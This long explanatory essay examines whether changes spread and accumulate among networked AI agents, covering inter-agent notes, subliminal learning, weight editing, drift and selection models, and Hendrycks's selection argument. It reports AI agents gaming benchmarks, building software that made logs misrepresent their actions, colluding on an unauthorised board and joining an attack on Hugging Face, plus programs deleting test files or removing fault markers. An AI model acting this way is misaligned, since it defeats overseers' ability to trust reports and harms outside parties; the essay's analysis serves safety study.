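These are good objections to the forecast of an AI worm, but they hardly apply to the notes. The exception is Bailey's argument that an AI worm would have to retrain its model to change its behaviour as it spreads, as some conventional worms do. Anthropic did not attempt this, and he thinks the passing of notes was the closest it came. He may be right about worms, but retraining is too strict a standard for drift, because an agent that reads new instructions at the start of each job can behave quite differently with the same weights.

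A better reason for caution is that the notes helped with a task where success is obvious, because the model either runs on the device or doesn't. Bad advice in such a task is usually noticed quickly. The result therefore supports the claim that useful notes accumulate, but provides little evidence about notes that are both useful and harmful.

Researchers also set up such exchanges deliberately. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces and one shared forum. The instances had to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine instances reached 0.97 in five more days. The score doesn't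 measure how much the forum contributed.

The group had worked on small Qwen models. Anthropic then applied the group's best method to Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was only half a point, which was not statistically significant. The instances tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they worked with. A discovery can therefore spread through a group without helping a receiver that differs from the senders. This limits the second premise somewhat, though not at the invented company, where all 1,000 agents run on one model and do similar work.

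### Training data from another model

People can at least read code and notes, but the third route can carry a trait in data that a person could read in full without finding the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the experiment takes two models, a teacher and a student, and has four steps:

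1. The researchers give the teacher a trait through its prompt, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats.
2. They have it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982".
3. They train the student on those outputs, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers enthusiastically that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller downloadable model. Another group later showed it in a version of Google's Gemma.

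The traits pass mainly between teacher and student models that started from the same trained weights. A rough explanation is that a trait slightly alters all of the teacher's outputs, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those alterations, its own weights move in a similar direction, and it picks up the trait. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers changes it in ways unrelated to the trait.

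The shared-origin condition makes subliminal transfer less likely between competitors' models than between models within one laboratory. A developer that uses its current model to write training data for a modified copy of that model fully meets the condition. The agent in Irregular's experiment came close to meeting it by retraining the model it shared with an application, but nobody tested for subliminal effects.

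Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights have much less to worry about. The paper concentrates on downloadable models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for outside customers works, which also makes the most reliable cases of the effect hard to settle.

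A receiver can also learn from several teachers at once. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats models that train on one another's output as a biological population and tests the analogy in small networks and language models. Training a model on the average of its teachers' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several teachers, but letting each teacher keep its strongest contribution preserved it. Averaging would presumably also dilute a fault found in only one teacher, but not one they all share.

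The invented company's agents cannot pass on changes by this route because they cannot train anything, but the company's supplier can. If the supplier trains its next model on the agents' logs, habits from the skill library could end up in the weights, where deleting the skill would no longer remove them.

### Copied, merged and edited weights

Copying a model's weights transfers everything in the model, including traits that nobody knows about. The receiver only has to run the copy. The practical obstacles are that most commercial agents have no access to their own weights and that the files are very large.

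Anthropic's study of small devices ran into the second obstacle. Its most successful agent ran on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights that takes up more than a terabyte. In four of five trials on a simplified network, the agent set up a working model on all eight target devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the installed model was Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from a different developer. GLM-5.2 stayed on another server because the target devices could not have held it. Since the agent spread a different model's weights, the experiment does not show a system passing on changes to itself.

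Merging is a subtler form of copying. Engineers average the weights of two models with the same structure, which can give a single model the abilities of both. Gilestro merged language models that had specialised in different things, and the merged models outperformed all their parents. Merging failed between lineages that had learned conflicting conventions, but it worked between lineages that had only drifted apart. If that holds for large commercial models, a model that departed only gradually from the baseline could still merge with its relatives and pass the departure on.

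One model can also edit another directly. In *Masinate arengus ilmnevad bioloogialaadsed nähtused*, Kristjan Port, a technology commentator for Estonian public broadcasting, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, examined Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model from Alibaba. Qwen tended to get stuck in certain chains of reasoning. Astra rewrote 131,072 of Qwen's roughly 800 million weights, or about 0.016%, and the small model's performance on a mathematics test improved sixfold. Port stresses that Qwen already had the mathematical ability, and that the edit only removed most of a fault that had held it back.

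The experiment involved one large model and one tiny one, and Port's commentary is a second-hand account, so this evidence shows only that the route exists. It still weakens the assumption that differences between suppliers stop changes from passing between models, since Astra and Qwen come from competing companies. The receiving model also did not have to do anything for the change to pass.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

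The largest known exchange between agents was accidental. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for a way to cheat, noticed signs of one another's activity, and began leaving messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised.

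Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers were from the evaluation organisation METR and one was from Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

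At first the agents mostly sent questions and requests for help, in a clipped shorthand of their own. Later they mainly shared findings and ideas, mostly about how to get a passing score without solving the task. They also passed on assignments. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often handed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

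Many of these messages mattered only for the task at hand, but some outlasted the agents that wrote them, and the board became a shared memory that no engineer had designed. The test environment occasionally reset, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left everything it had written on the board. The board's founder gave a file of its research to a newer agent with the same task, and that agent later became the main coordinator. Agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found two or three days of accumulated work on the board.

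The agents also passed files to each other, including working tools. One group wrote software that altered how an agent's own commands ran, so that the log no longer matched what the agent had done. The group posted the software, and others tried it. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of its use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), always in small tests.

Those agents changed part of the software around their models, and most got the change from another agent. Nobody had asked for these changes, which makes them closer to the drift argument than anything in the laboratory experiments. They still fall short of self-modification in the sense used here. Each agent's altered software served a single task and disappeared when that task ended, and the investigators' core findings include no change to any model's weights. Chen and colleagues likewise use the incident to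 illustrate how influence moves from one place to another, and note that self-evolution itself was not what went wrong.

The agents' readiness to adopt one another's plans is harder to interpret. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

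The alarming rate of ninety per cent comes from an unusual group. These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Many had found the board because they were already trying to cheat, and they shared an objective that made each other's work valuable. The percentages are also estimates, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to sort the records and warn that those agents were often unreliable.

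A company's coding agents run on the same model and do the same kind of work, and each benefits from a trick that makes the work faster.

### When a change spreads and when it dies out

Whether a change takes over a network or fades depends on three quantities, which epidemiologists combine in much the same way for infections:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption × days before removal.

R is the average number of other agents to which one agent passes the change before someone or something removes the change. The change spreads if R is above 1, because each carrier then produces more than one new carrier on average, and dies out if R is below 1. A contact is any occasion when another agent could pick up the change, such as reading a note that recommends it.

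Suppose that each carrier of the invented company's test-skipping skill has 20 contacts a day, that the chance of adoption at each contact is 2%, and that the skill stays in an agent for five days before a check removes it. Then

R = 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2.

One agent passes the skill to two others, those two pass it to four more, and those four pass it to eight. If nothing slowed the doubling, the total number of agents with the skill would pass 1,000 after nine rounds. Each round takes at most five days, so this would take at most 45 days.

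If the company removes the skill after two days instead, R = 20 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.8. The first agent then passes it to 0.8 others on average, those pass it to 0.64 more, and so on. The total (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) is 5, so the skill reaches an average of five agents, including the first, before it disappears. R reaches 1 at 2.5 days, so in this example checking every other day is fast enough to stop the spread but checking twice a week is not, even though the agents behave identically in both cases.

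The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every agent has the same number of contacts, and meets the others at random.
- Each contact has the same chance of leading to adoption, whatever happened at earlier ones.
- The skill stays the same as it passes from agent to agent.
- Removal is complete, and happens after the same time everywhere.
- Nearly all of the agents that a carrier meets do not yet have the skill.

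The last assumption holds only at the start, because as the skill spreads, more contacts are with agents that already have it. Under the standard epidemic equations with R = 2, if agents never take the skill up again after removal, about 80% of them will have had it at some point. If they can pick it up again the next day, the network settles at about half of the agents having it at any time. Even with R = 2, about one in five such changes dies out early by chance, for example because the first carrier passes it to no other agent.

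Of the numbers in the formula, a company is least likely to know the chance of adoption. The 2% here is invented, and the true figure must differ between skills, since an agent is more likely to adopt one that visibly saves it time. The 90% from the OpenAI incident can't replace it, because the formula uses the chance per contact, and those agents had read many messages over many hours. As an extreme case, though, if an agent had 20 contacts a day and a 90% chance of adoption at each, the company would have to remove the skill within 80 minutes to keep R below 1.

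A shared library also breaks the assumption about contacts. Agents that pass notes to one another can reach only a limited number of others in a day, but all 1,000 agents can see a library entry as soon as it appears. The formula therefore understates how fast a change can start to spread. Engineers can stop all new contacts through the entry at once by deleting it. They must still find every agent that has copied the skill into its own harness, including any that has since changed the limit from ten lines to fifty and saved the result under another name.

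## What drift is, and when small changes add up

A skill can spread to all 1,000 of the invented company's agents and be as harmless as a new file viewer. The third premise is that changes spread and also accumulate into drift.

An engineer can say that a system has drifted only if there is a baseline and a numerical measure of the system's distance from that baseline. The system must also have gone through repeated changes that build on one another, without anyone having decided where it should end up. Approving each step, as an engineer might have done with the test-skipping skill, doesn't count as deciding on the result.

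### Departures that are not drift

If the company decides that agents may skip tests when they only correct spelling in a manual, the agents' behaviour departs from the baseline on purpose. This is planned improvement, even if the plan turns out to be bad, and the newly approved version becomes the baseline.

A single bad update from the supplier can do more damage than months of drift, but going back to the old model undoes the change. Drift accumulates over many edits, so there may be no single edit whose removal would help.

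An outside attack is harder to distinguish from drift, because in both cases nobody responsible for the system chose the result. An attacker could even plant hundreds of small edits that look like drift. But someone is directing those edits, so the company has a culprit to look for and should expect the attacker to try new methods when it blocks the old ones. It makes more sense to treat an attack as a security problem.

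Researchers also use "goal drift" to mean that an agent gradually stops following its instructions during one long conversation or task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines this by comparing the agent's steps with a set of correct ways to do the task. Drift begins at the first step from which the agent no longer keeps to any of them. The agent may later return to correct behaviour for a few steps before leaving it again, so a spot check can easily miss the drift. This kind of drift doesn't change any stored state, so the next task starts from the approved version.

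### How the measure and the environment affect the answer

The same history can show drift on one measure and not on another. In the company's first two months, the share of repairs that reached customers untested rose from almost none to more than half, which is drift. Over the same period, the share of risky actions that agents took without asking, such as deleting a customer's files, may not have changed, because skipping a test doesn't delete anything. If so, an engineer who tracked only risky actions would correctly report that this measure was stable but would miss the drift in testing.

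The choice of baseline also matters. If the company approves whatever is running at the end of each month without looking closely, every monthly comparison will show a small change, while the difference from the first day's version keeps growing.

Behaviour can also shift even when the system stays the same. Suppose the agents take 50% of their risky actions without asking when they work on databases, and 10% elsewhere. If database work accounts for half of all risky actions, the overall rate is 30%. If customers then send more database jobs and that share rises to 80%, the rate becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

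A steady rate can hide drift in the same way. If the agents' rates rise to 60% on databases and 20% elsewhere, while database work falls to a quarter of risky actions, the overall rate is still 30%. An engineer can tell these cases apart by running the approved version and the current one on the same jobs. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the system.

### A model of accumulating changes

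Let x(t) be the departure from the baseline after t changes, in percentage points. With a baseline of 30% of risky actions taken without asking, x = 5 means that the rate is now 35%. A simple model of how x develops is

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + b + noise.

Here b is the bias, the average push from one change. The noise is the rest of each change's effect, which averages zero. The strength of correction, k, is the fraction of the existing departure that correction removes between one change and the next. For the invented company, b is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

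An engineer would learn very little from looking at one change at a time. The bias is a tenth the size of the typical noise, and if the noise follows a bell curve, about 46% of changes make the agents more cautious. But without correction (k = 0), the total bias grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 changes, the mean departure and the standard deviation are both 5 points. After 400 changes, the mean is 0.05 × 400 = 20 points and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √400 = 10. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the agents act without asking between 40% and 60% of the time.

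The departure can become large even without bias. If b is 0, the model is a random walk, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the typical spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time. After 400 changes the standard deviation is 10 points, and the agents are as likely to have become more cautious as less cautious.

In this unbiased case, the company's average can drift much further and faster when agents share changes. If 1,000 agents each made 400 changes independently, their departures from the baseline would nearly cancel, and the average would probably stay within 0.6 points of it. If they all took the same 400 changes from one library, they would move together, and the standard deviation of the average would be the full 10 points. At one lasting edit a week, a single agent needs almost eight years to make 400 changes, but a library that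 collects every agent's edits receives 400 in under three days.

Now suppose that correction removes a tenth of the departure each time (k = 0.1). The mean stops rising when the correction equals the bias, at k·x = b, so x = b/k = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 points. The variance settles where the new noise replaces exactly what correction removes:

variance = 0.5² / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.25/0.19 ≈ 1.3,

which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Four hundred changes or four million make no difference to either figure. Many changes alone therefore do not make drift unbounded.

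Weaker correction also sets a limit, but possibly a useless one:

| Strength of correction (k) | Mean departure after 400 changes | Standard deviation | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 points | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 16.5 points | 8.3 | 50 points |
| 0.01 | 4.9 points | 3.5 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 1.1 | 0.5 points |

With k = 0.001, the agents would eventually take 80% of their risky actions without asking. Drift would have a limit, but no one would call it under control. (The row with no limit describes the equation. A real rate can't rise above 100%.)

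*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies a continuous-time version of this model to a drift score between 0 and 1, which combines broken rules with changes in an agent's mix of actions. The long-run mean is again the natural drift rate divided by the recovery rate. The paper proposes designing systems so that the recovery rate exceeds the drift rate, which keeps the expected score below 1. But 1 is the worst possible score, so a system could meet this criterion and still settle close to 1.

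Correction counts towards k only if it pulls the system back towards the original baseline. A check that compares each version only with the one before it doesn't do this. If the company rejected any edit that raised the rate by more than 2 points, it would reject almost nothing, because a change that large is about four standard deviations from the average. The departure would build up almost as if there were no check.

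In the model, b and k are also fixed, but either could change in practice. An agent that edits a test or removes an approval step may lower k for every later change. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the long-run departure rises from 0.5 points to 5, even though the edits are no worse than before. The bias could also grow, for instance if selection favours skills that save time and asking permission takes time. So the equation doesn't settle the third premise, but it makes a vague worry about many changes more specific by identifying two quantities to measure. The values used here are invented.

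### The chance that a property survives

Some properties are either intact or lost, such as a rule that no agent deletes customer data without approval. Suppose that such a property survives each change with probability 0.99. If the changes are independent and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that it survives 100 changes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance of keeping the property through 400 changes is about 2%. To raise that to 90%, the company would need each change to have no more than about a 1 in 3,800 chance of breaking the property.

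Repair changes this calculation as much as correction changes the drift model. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking an intact property and a 10% chance of repairing a broken one, the property will be intact about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 91% of the time in the long run, however many changes there are.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. If a single hidden flaw is present 1% of the time, and all 100 changes are harmful when it is present and none are when it is absent, the property survives with probability 0.99. If exactly one of the 100 changes always breaks the property, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the property never survives. In both cases, each change taken alone has a 0.99 chance of preserving the property. Bhardwaj and colleagues give general bounds for chains of agents, which for 100 changes are exactly 0 and 0.99.

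In practice, the same model writes most of the edits, so changes that threaten a property probably have causes in common. This makes survival more likely than the simple product suggests. Suppose that no edit can break half of the company's properties, and the other half survive each edit with probability 0.98. The average is still 0.99, but about 57% of the properties survive 100 changes. Survival is less likely than the product suggests if early edits make later ones more dangerous, for example by deleting the tests that protected a property. If the chance of survival is 0.99 for each of the first 50 changes and 0.97 for each of the next 50, the chance of surviving all 100 falls to 13%.

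Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem when a company relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. In an evaluation of 18,000 two-agent missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when two instances of the same model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Replacing one instance with a different model significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing a model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

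Suppose two automatic reviewers each miss 10% of harmful edits. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of harmful edits would get past both. With a 90% overlap, about 9.5% would, so the second reviewer would catch very few of the edits the first missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the overlap statistic depends partly on how often each agent fails, so the real overlap could be quite different for edits that reviewers seldom miss.

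### The Agent Drift simulations

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for drift among several agents. It defines agent drift as a progressive decline in agents' behaviour, decisions and coherence with one another over long sequences of interactions, and distinguishes three forms. In semantic drift, the output departs from the original intent, as when a financial agent's reports slowly shift in focus from risks to opportunities. In coordination drift, the ways agents agree and share work break down. In behavioural drift, agents develop strategies they did not have at the start, such as storing results in the chat history instead of the proper memory tool.

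Rath combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the order in which agents use their tools, and how often a person has to step in. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and counts a system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

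Rath reports large effects. The index fell below 0.85, the threshold for detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human help about three times as often. The index's decline also sped up, from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400.

All of these numbers come from a simulation of 847 workflows, which Rath ran with software meant to imitate GPT-4 and Claude models. Even the "expert" labels that marked answers as correct were synthetic. The acceleration is therefore a result of how Rath built the simulation and gives no independent evidence that real agents' errors lead to more errors. The same limit applies to the results for the remedies, including the 70% reduction in simulated drift from repeatedly showing agents examples from the baseline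 period.

Readers can easily miss that Rath's work is simulated, partly because its discussion of limitations refers to financial services data and 18-month observation windows. An engineering blog post, *When AI Builds Itself*, relies on this work to list agent drift as "observed in multi-agent studies."

The definitions may be more useful than the numbers, because the index doesn't distinguish drift from changes people make deliberately. If engineers gave their agents a better tool, the agents' habits would change and several of the 12 measures would fall, just as they would in drift. Using the first 20 interactions as the baseline has a similar weakness, because people may never have approved how the agents behaved then.

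### Goal drift in real language models

Most measurements of drift in real models cover single conversations. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted an equation of almost the same form as the drift model. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules that required, among other things, exactly three bullet points and a formal tone. New instructions worked against the rules by asking for things like a personal anecdote. At each turn, the researchers measured how much a model's word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. The difference fluctuated around a steady level and did not keep growing.

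The fit doesn't establish a restoring force, though they interpret this as one. In the drift model's terms, their estimate of k without reminders was about 1.05 for the larger of two LLaMA models and 1.43 for the smaller. At k = 1, nothing carries over from one turn to the next, and unrelated random numbers would produce the same estimate. The experiment is good evidence that the distance didn't accumulate over eight turns, but weak evidence that anything was pulling it back. Restating the instructions lowered the estimated long-run level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller model, but the larger model's level rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. In a separate set of simulated customer conversations, reminders lowered the average distance by 6% to 12% for all three models tested.

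Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied much longer tasks. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with a given goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails in favour of the opposite goal, profit, but none ordered it to switch. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure.

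With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more forceful instruction to pursue only the assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every model.

Agents had more trouble when their instructions told them to pursue profit first and return to low emissions later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no wrong stocks after the switch back to low emissions, but it drifted by increasingly failing to sell those it already held.

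To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they instead filled the history with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than forgotten an instruction given much earlier. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

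These agents had no lasting changes, so a new conversation would have removed the whole departure at once, which in the drift model is correction with k = 1. The departure could persist if somebody gave the transcript to another agent, as a company might when it replaces a model halfway through a long job.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested that handover in the same stock-trading simulation. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although neither had drifted on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a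 harder version where the goal changed after 32 steps.

Most of these models would have appeared safe from drift in a test that started each one with a clean history. This matters for the invented company, whose agents often begin with notes, skills and half-finished work from other agents. Inheriting a departure is not inevitable, though, since one model resisted it throughout.

The effect was weaker in a second setting. Menon and colleagues asked agents to order a hospital emergency room queue by whether patients had insurance, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the most severe cases first. When models took over from one that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable part of the drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They also note that the models may have had their own preferences between the two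 goals. "Drift" is an awkward word here because an agent that departs from these instructions is treating the sickest patients first.

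## Whether selection would favour versions nobody wanted

If the agents' edits are as likely to make them more cautious as less cautious, drift has no overall direction. Selection, in which some versions survive or spread more than others, can give it one. In the invented company, the test-skipping skill spread because it made jobs finish sooner. Few agents would have adopted an equally well-written skill that added a second round of tests. The library could therefore fill with risky skills even if the agents wrote just as many careful ones, which would have the same effect as the bias in the drift model.

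### The conditions for evolution by selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions under which a population evolves by selection: its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires DNA or anything alive. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies them to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

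The invented company's agents all run on the same model weights, but their harnesses and skills vary. Selection among them can therefore favour one skill over another, but not a more honest model. Across the industry the models vary too, because different laboratories train them and customers adapt them.

Inheritance is the easiest condition to meet. An agent that loads a skill gets an exact copy, and Hendrycks also counts looser kinds of resemblance, such as imitation or the reuse of training data. The notes that Anthropic's small models left for their successors would qualify. Selection may not even require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by selection even if none of its members reproduce. For example, harnesses that a company's engineers find awkward to switch off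 could outlast the rest.

Unequal copying happens whenever agents load the skills that save them time, or when the Darwin Gödel Machine selects high-scoring parents more often. It also happens outside AI. Alex Washburne, a theoretical biologist, points out that tools have always replicated through the people who used them, and Hendrycks describes web browsers the same way. Internet Explorer died out, Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

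Networked AI systems therefore meet all three conditions now, at least in their harnesses and skills. Browsers such as Chrome also meet them, yet few people worry that browsers will evolve out of control. Meeting the conditions shows only that selection happens. Which versions it favours depends on which traits lead to more copying and on who can stop a copy.

### How fast copying can remove a safety check

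Suppose that half of the company's agents run a safety check before each repair and half skip it. The check takes time, so the agents that run it succeed on 50% of their tasks and the others on 60%. After each round, the company replaces all 1,000 agents with copies of the old ones, in proportion to their successes. The share that runs the check after one round is

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 45%.

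Each round multiplies the ratio of checkers to skippers by 0.50/0.60, or 5/6. After ten rounds the ratio is (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16, and about 14% of the agents still run the check. No agent has edited anything, and nobody at the company has decided to drop the check.

If the company screens the copies and removes a quarter of those that skip the check, a skipper leaves 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 copies for every 0.50 that a checker leaves. The checking share then rises to about 74% in ten rounds. It rises only if the company removes more than one in six skippers. If the company removed only one in ten, the checking share would still fall, to about 32% after ten rounds, and would keep falling.

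The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of how a trait changes in frequency, gives the same result and shows what each condition contributes:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Here z is 1 for an agent that runs the check and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent itself. The first term measures selection. In the first round it is −0.025/0.55, a fall of about 4.5 percentage points in the share of agents that run the check. This term would be zero if all the agents ran the check, if none did, or if all left the same number of copies.

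The second term measures how much copies differ from their parents, and is zero when they are exact. If half of all copies ran the check regardless of what their parents did, this term would be +4.5 points and would cancel the selection. It also includes an agent's deliberate edits to itself, which can add to the effect of selection or work against it.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks goes well beyond the claim that selection occurs. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

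1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces will lead people to hand over decisions and relax oversight, which may leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that sometimes produce altruism in animals and people are unlikely to protect people from AI.
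4. AI agents will become more capable than people, who will then struggle to control selfish ones.
5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, and humanity could lose control of its future.

"Selfish" here is a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control. By that standard, the test-skipping skill is selfish because it spreads at the expense of the company's customers.

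For the third premise, Hendrycks compares an agent whose instructions forbid it to break the law with one whose instructions only forbid it to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would help it. It will do better on average as long as people rarely catch it. In the worked example, this condition holds if screening removes fewer than one skipper in six.

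His main historical evidence for the second premise is that competition has already made AI less transparent. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The learning systems that replaced such programs perform better but are harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers trade transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish agents, because modern chess programs are much stronger than Deep Blue and no harder to switch off.

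*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticises Hendrycks for offering a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biology and economics would use a formal model. The criticism is fair, and the small model above shows why it matters. In that model, the safety check nearly vanishes when the company removes one skipper in ten and spreads when it removes one in four. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how far competition weakens the screening. His paper gives reasons to expect some weakening but doesn't estimate how much. He does allow that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection.

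### Unplanned results in Tierra

Biologists have watched programs evolve since the early 1990s. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray designed, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and copying errors supplied variation. The only selective pressure was for rapid copying, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. The programs became shorter and shorter because short programs take less time to copy. Some then began to run their neighbours' copying code instead of their own.

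Ray had not planned these parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how programs that exploited the parasites then appeared, along with defences against parasites.

But Ray had set the conditions that made all of this possible. An earlier system of the same kind, Steen Rasmussen's Coreworld, produced so many unstable programs that it was useless for experiments. Ray's main improvement was a rule that no program could write outside its own private memory. The parasites never broke this rule, because it did not forbid running code that belonged to other programs. So an experimenter can control the conditions completely and still fail to foresee what will evolve under them.

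Tierra's programs had no assigned goal, but unplanned results also appear when people choose the goal. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on such experiments, describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by selection. Researchers gave it a sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with a stored file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, and after that every program that ran got a perfect score, not just the one that had deleted it.

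### Whether people are the breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that selection acts on AI but distinguish blind selection from domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* says the difference is who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and a dog that attacks a person usually has no more puppies. AI companies likewise decide which models to keep, and their customers and regulators want obedient, helpful ones. On this view, people are breeding AI to be the opposite of selfish.

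In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, use nearly the same distinction to reach a more worrying conclusion. They discuss AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without such control. They think evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends, and they fear a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

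Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduce in the wild. He is right that people control the experiment, but one of the agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that would have exposed its fault. Controlling the benchmark therefore did not guarantee a result that people wanted.

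Müller and colleagues also argue that domestic animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the cow, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry answers that developers spent decades selecting chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. This shows that ability and a drive to escape are separate. But a chess program can't edit its own tests, so its good record is weak evidence about agents that can.

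*Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can examine only its behaviour, which limits their chance of finding rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous on one task in 10,000. A test of 200 tasks, the most that any agent faced on the Darwin Gödel Machine's main benchmark, would reveal this only about 2% of the time. If a company then made 1,000 copies and each did ten tasks a day, the disaster would happen about once a day.

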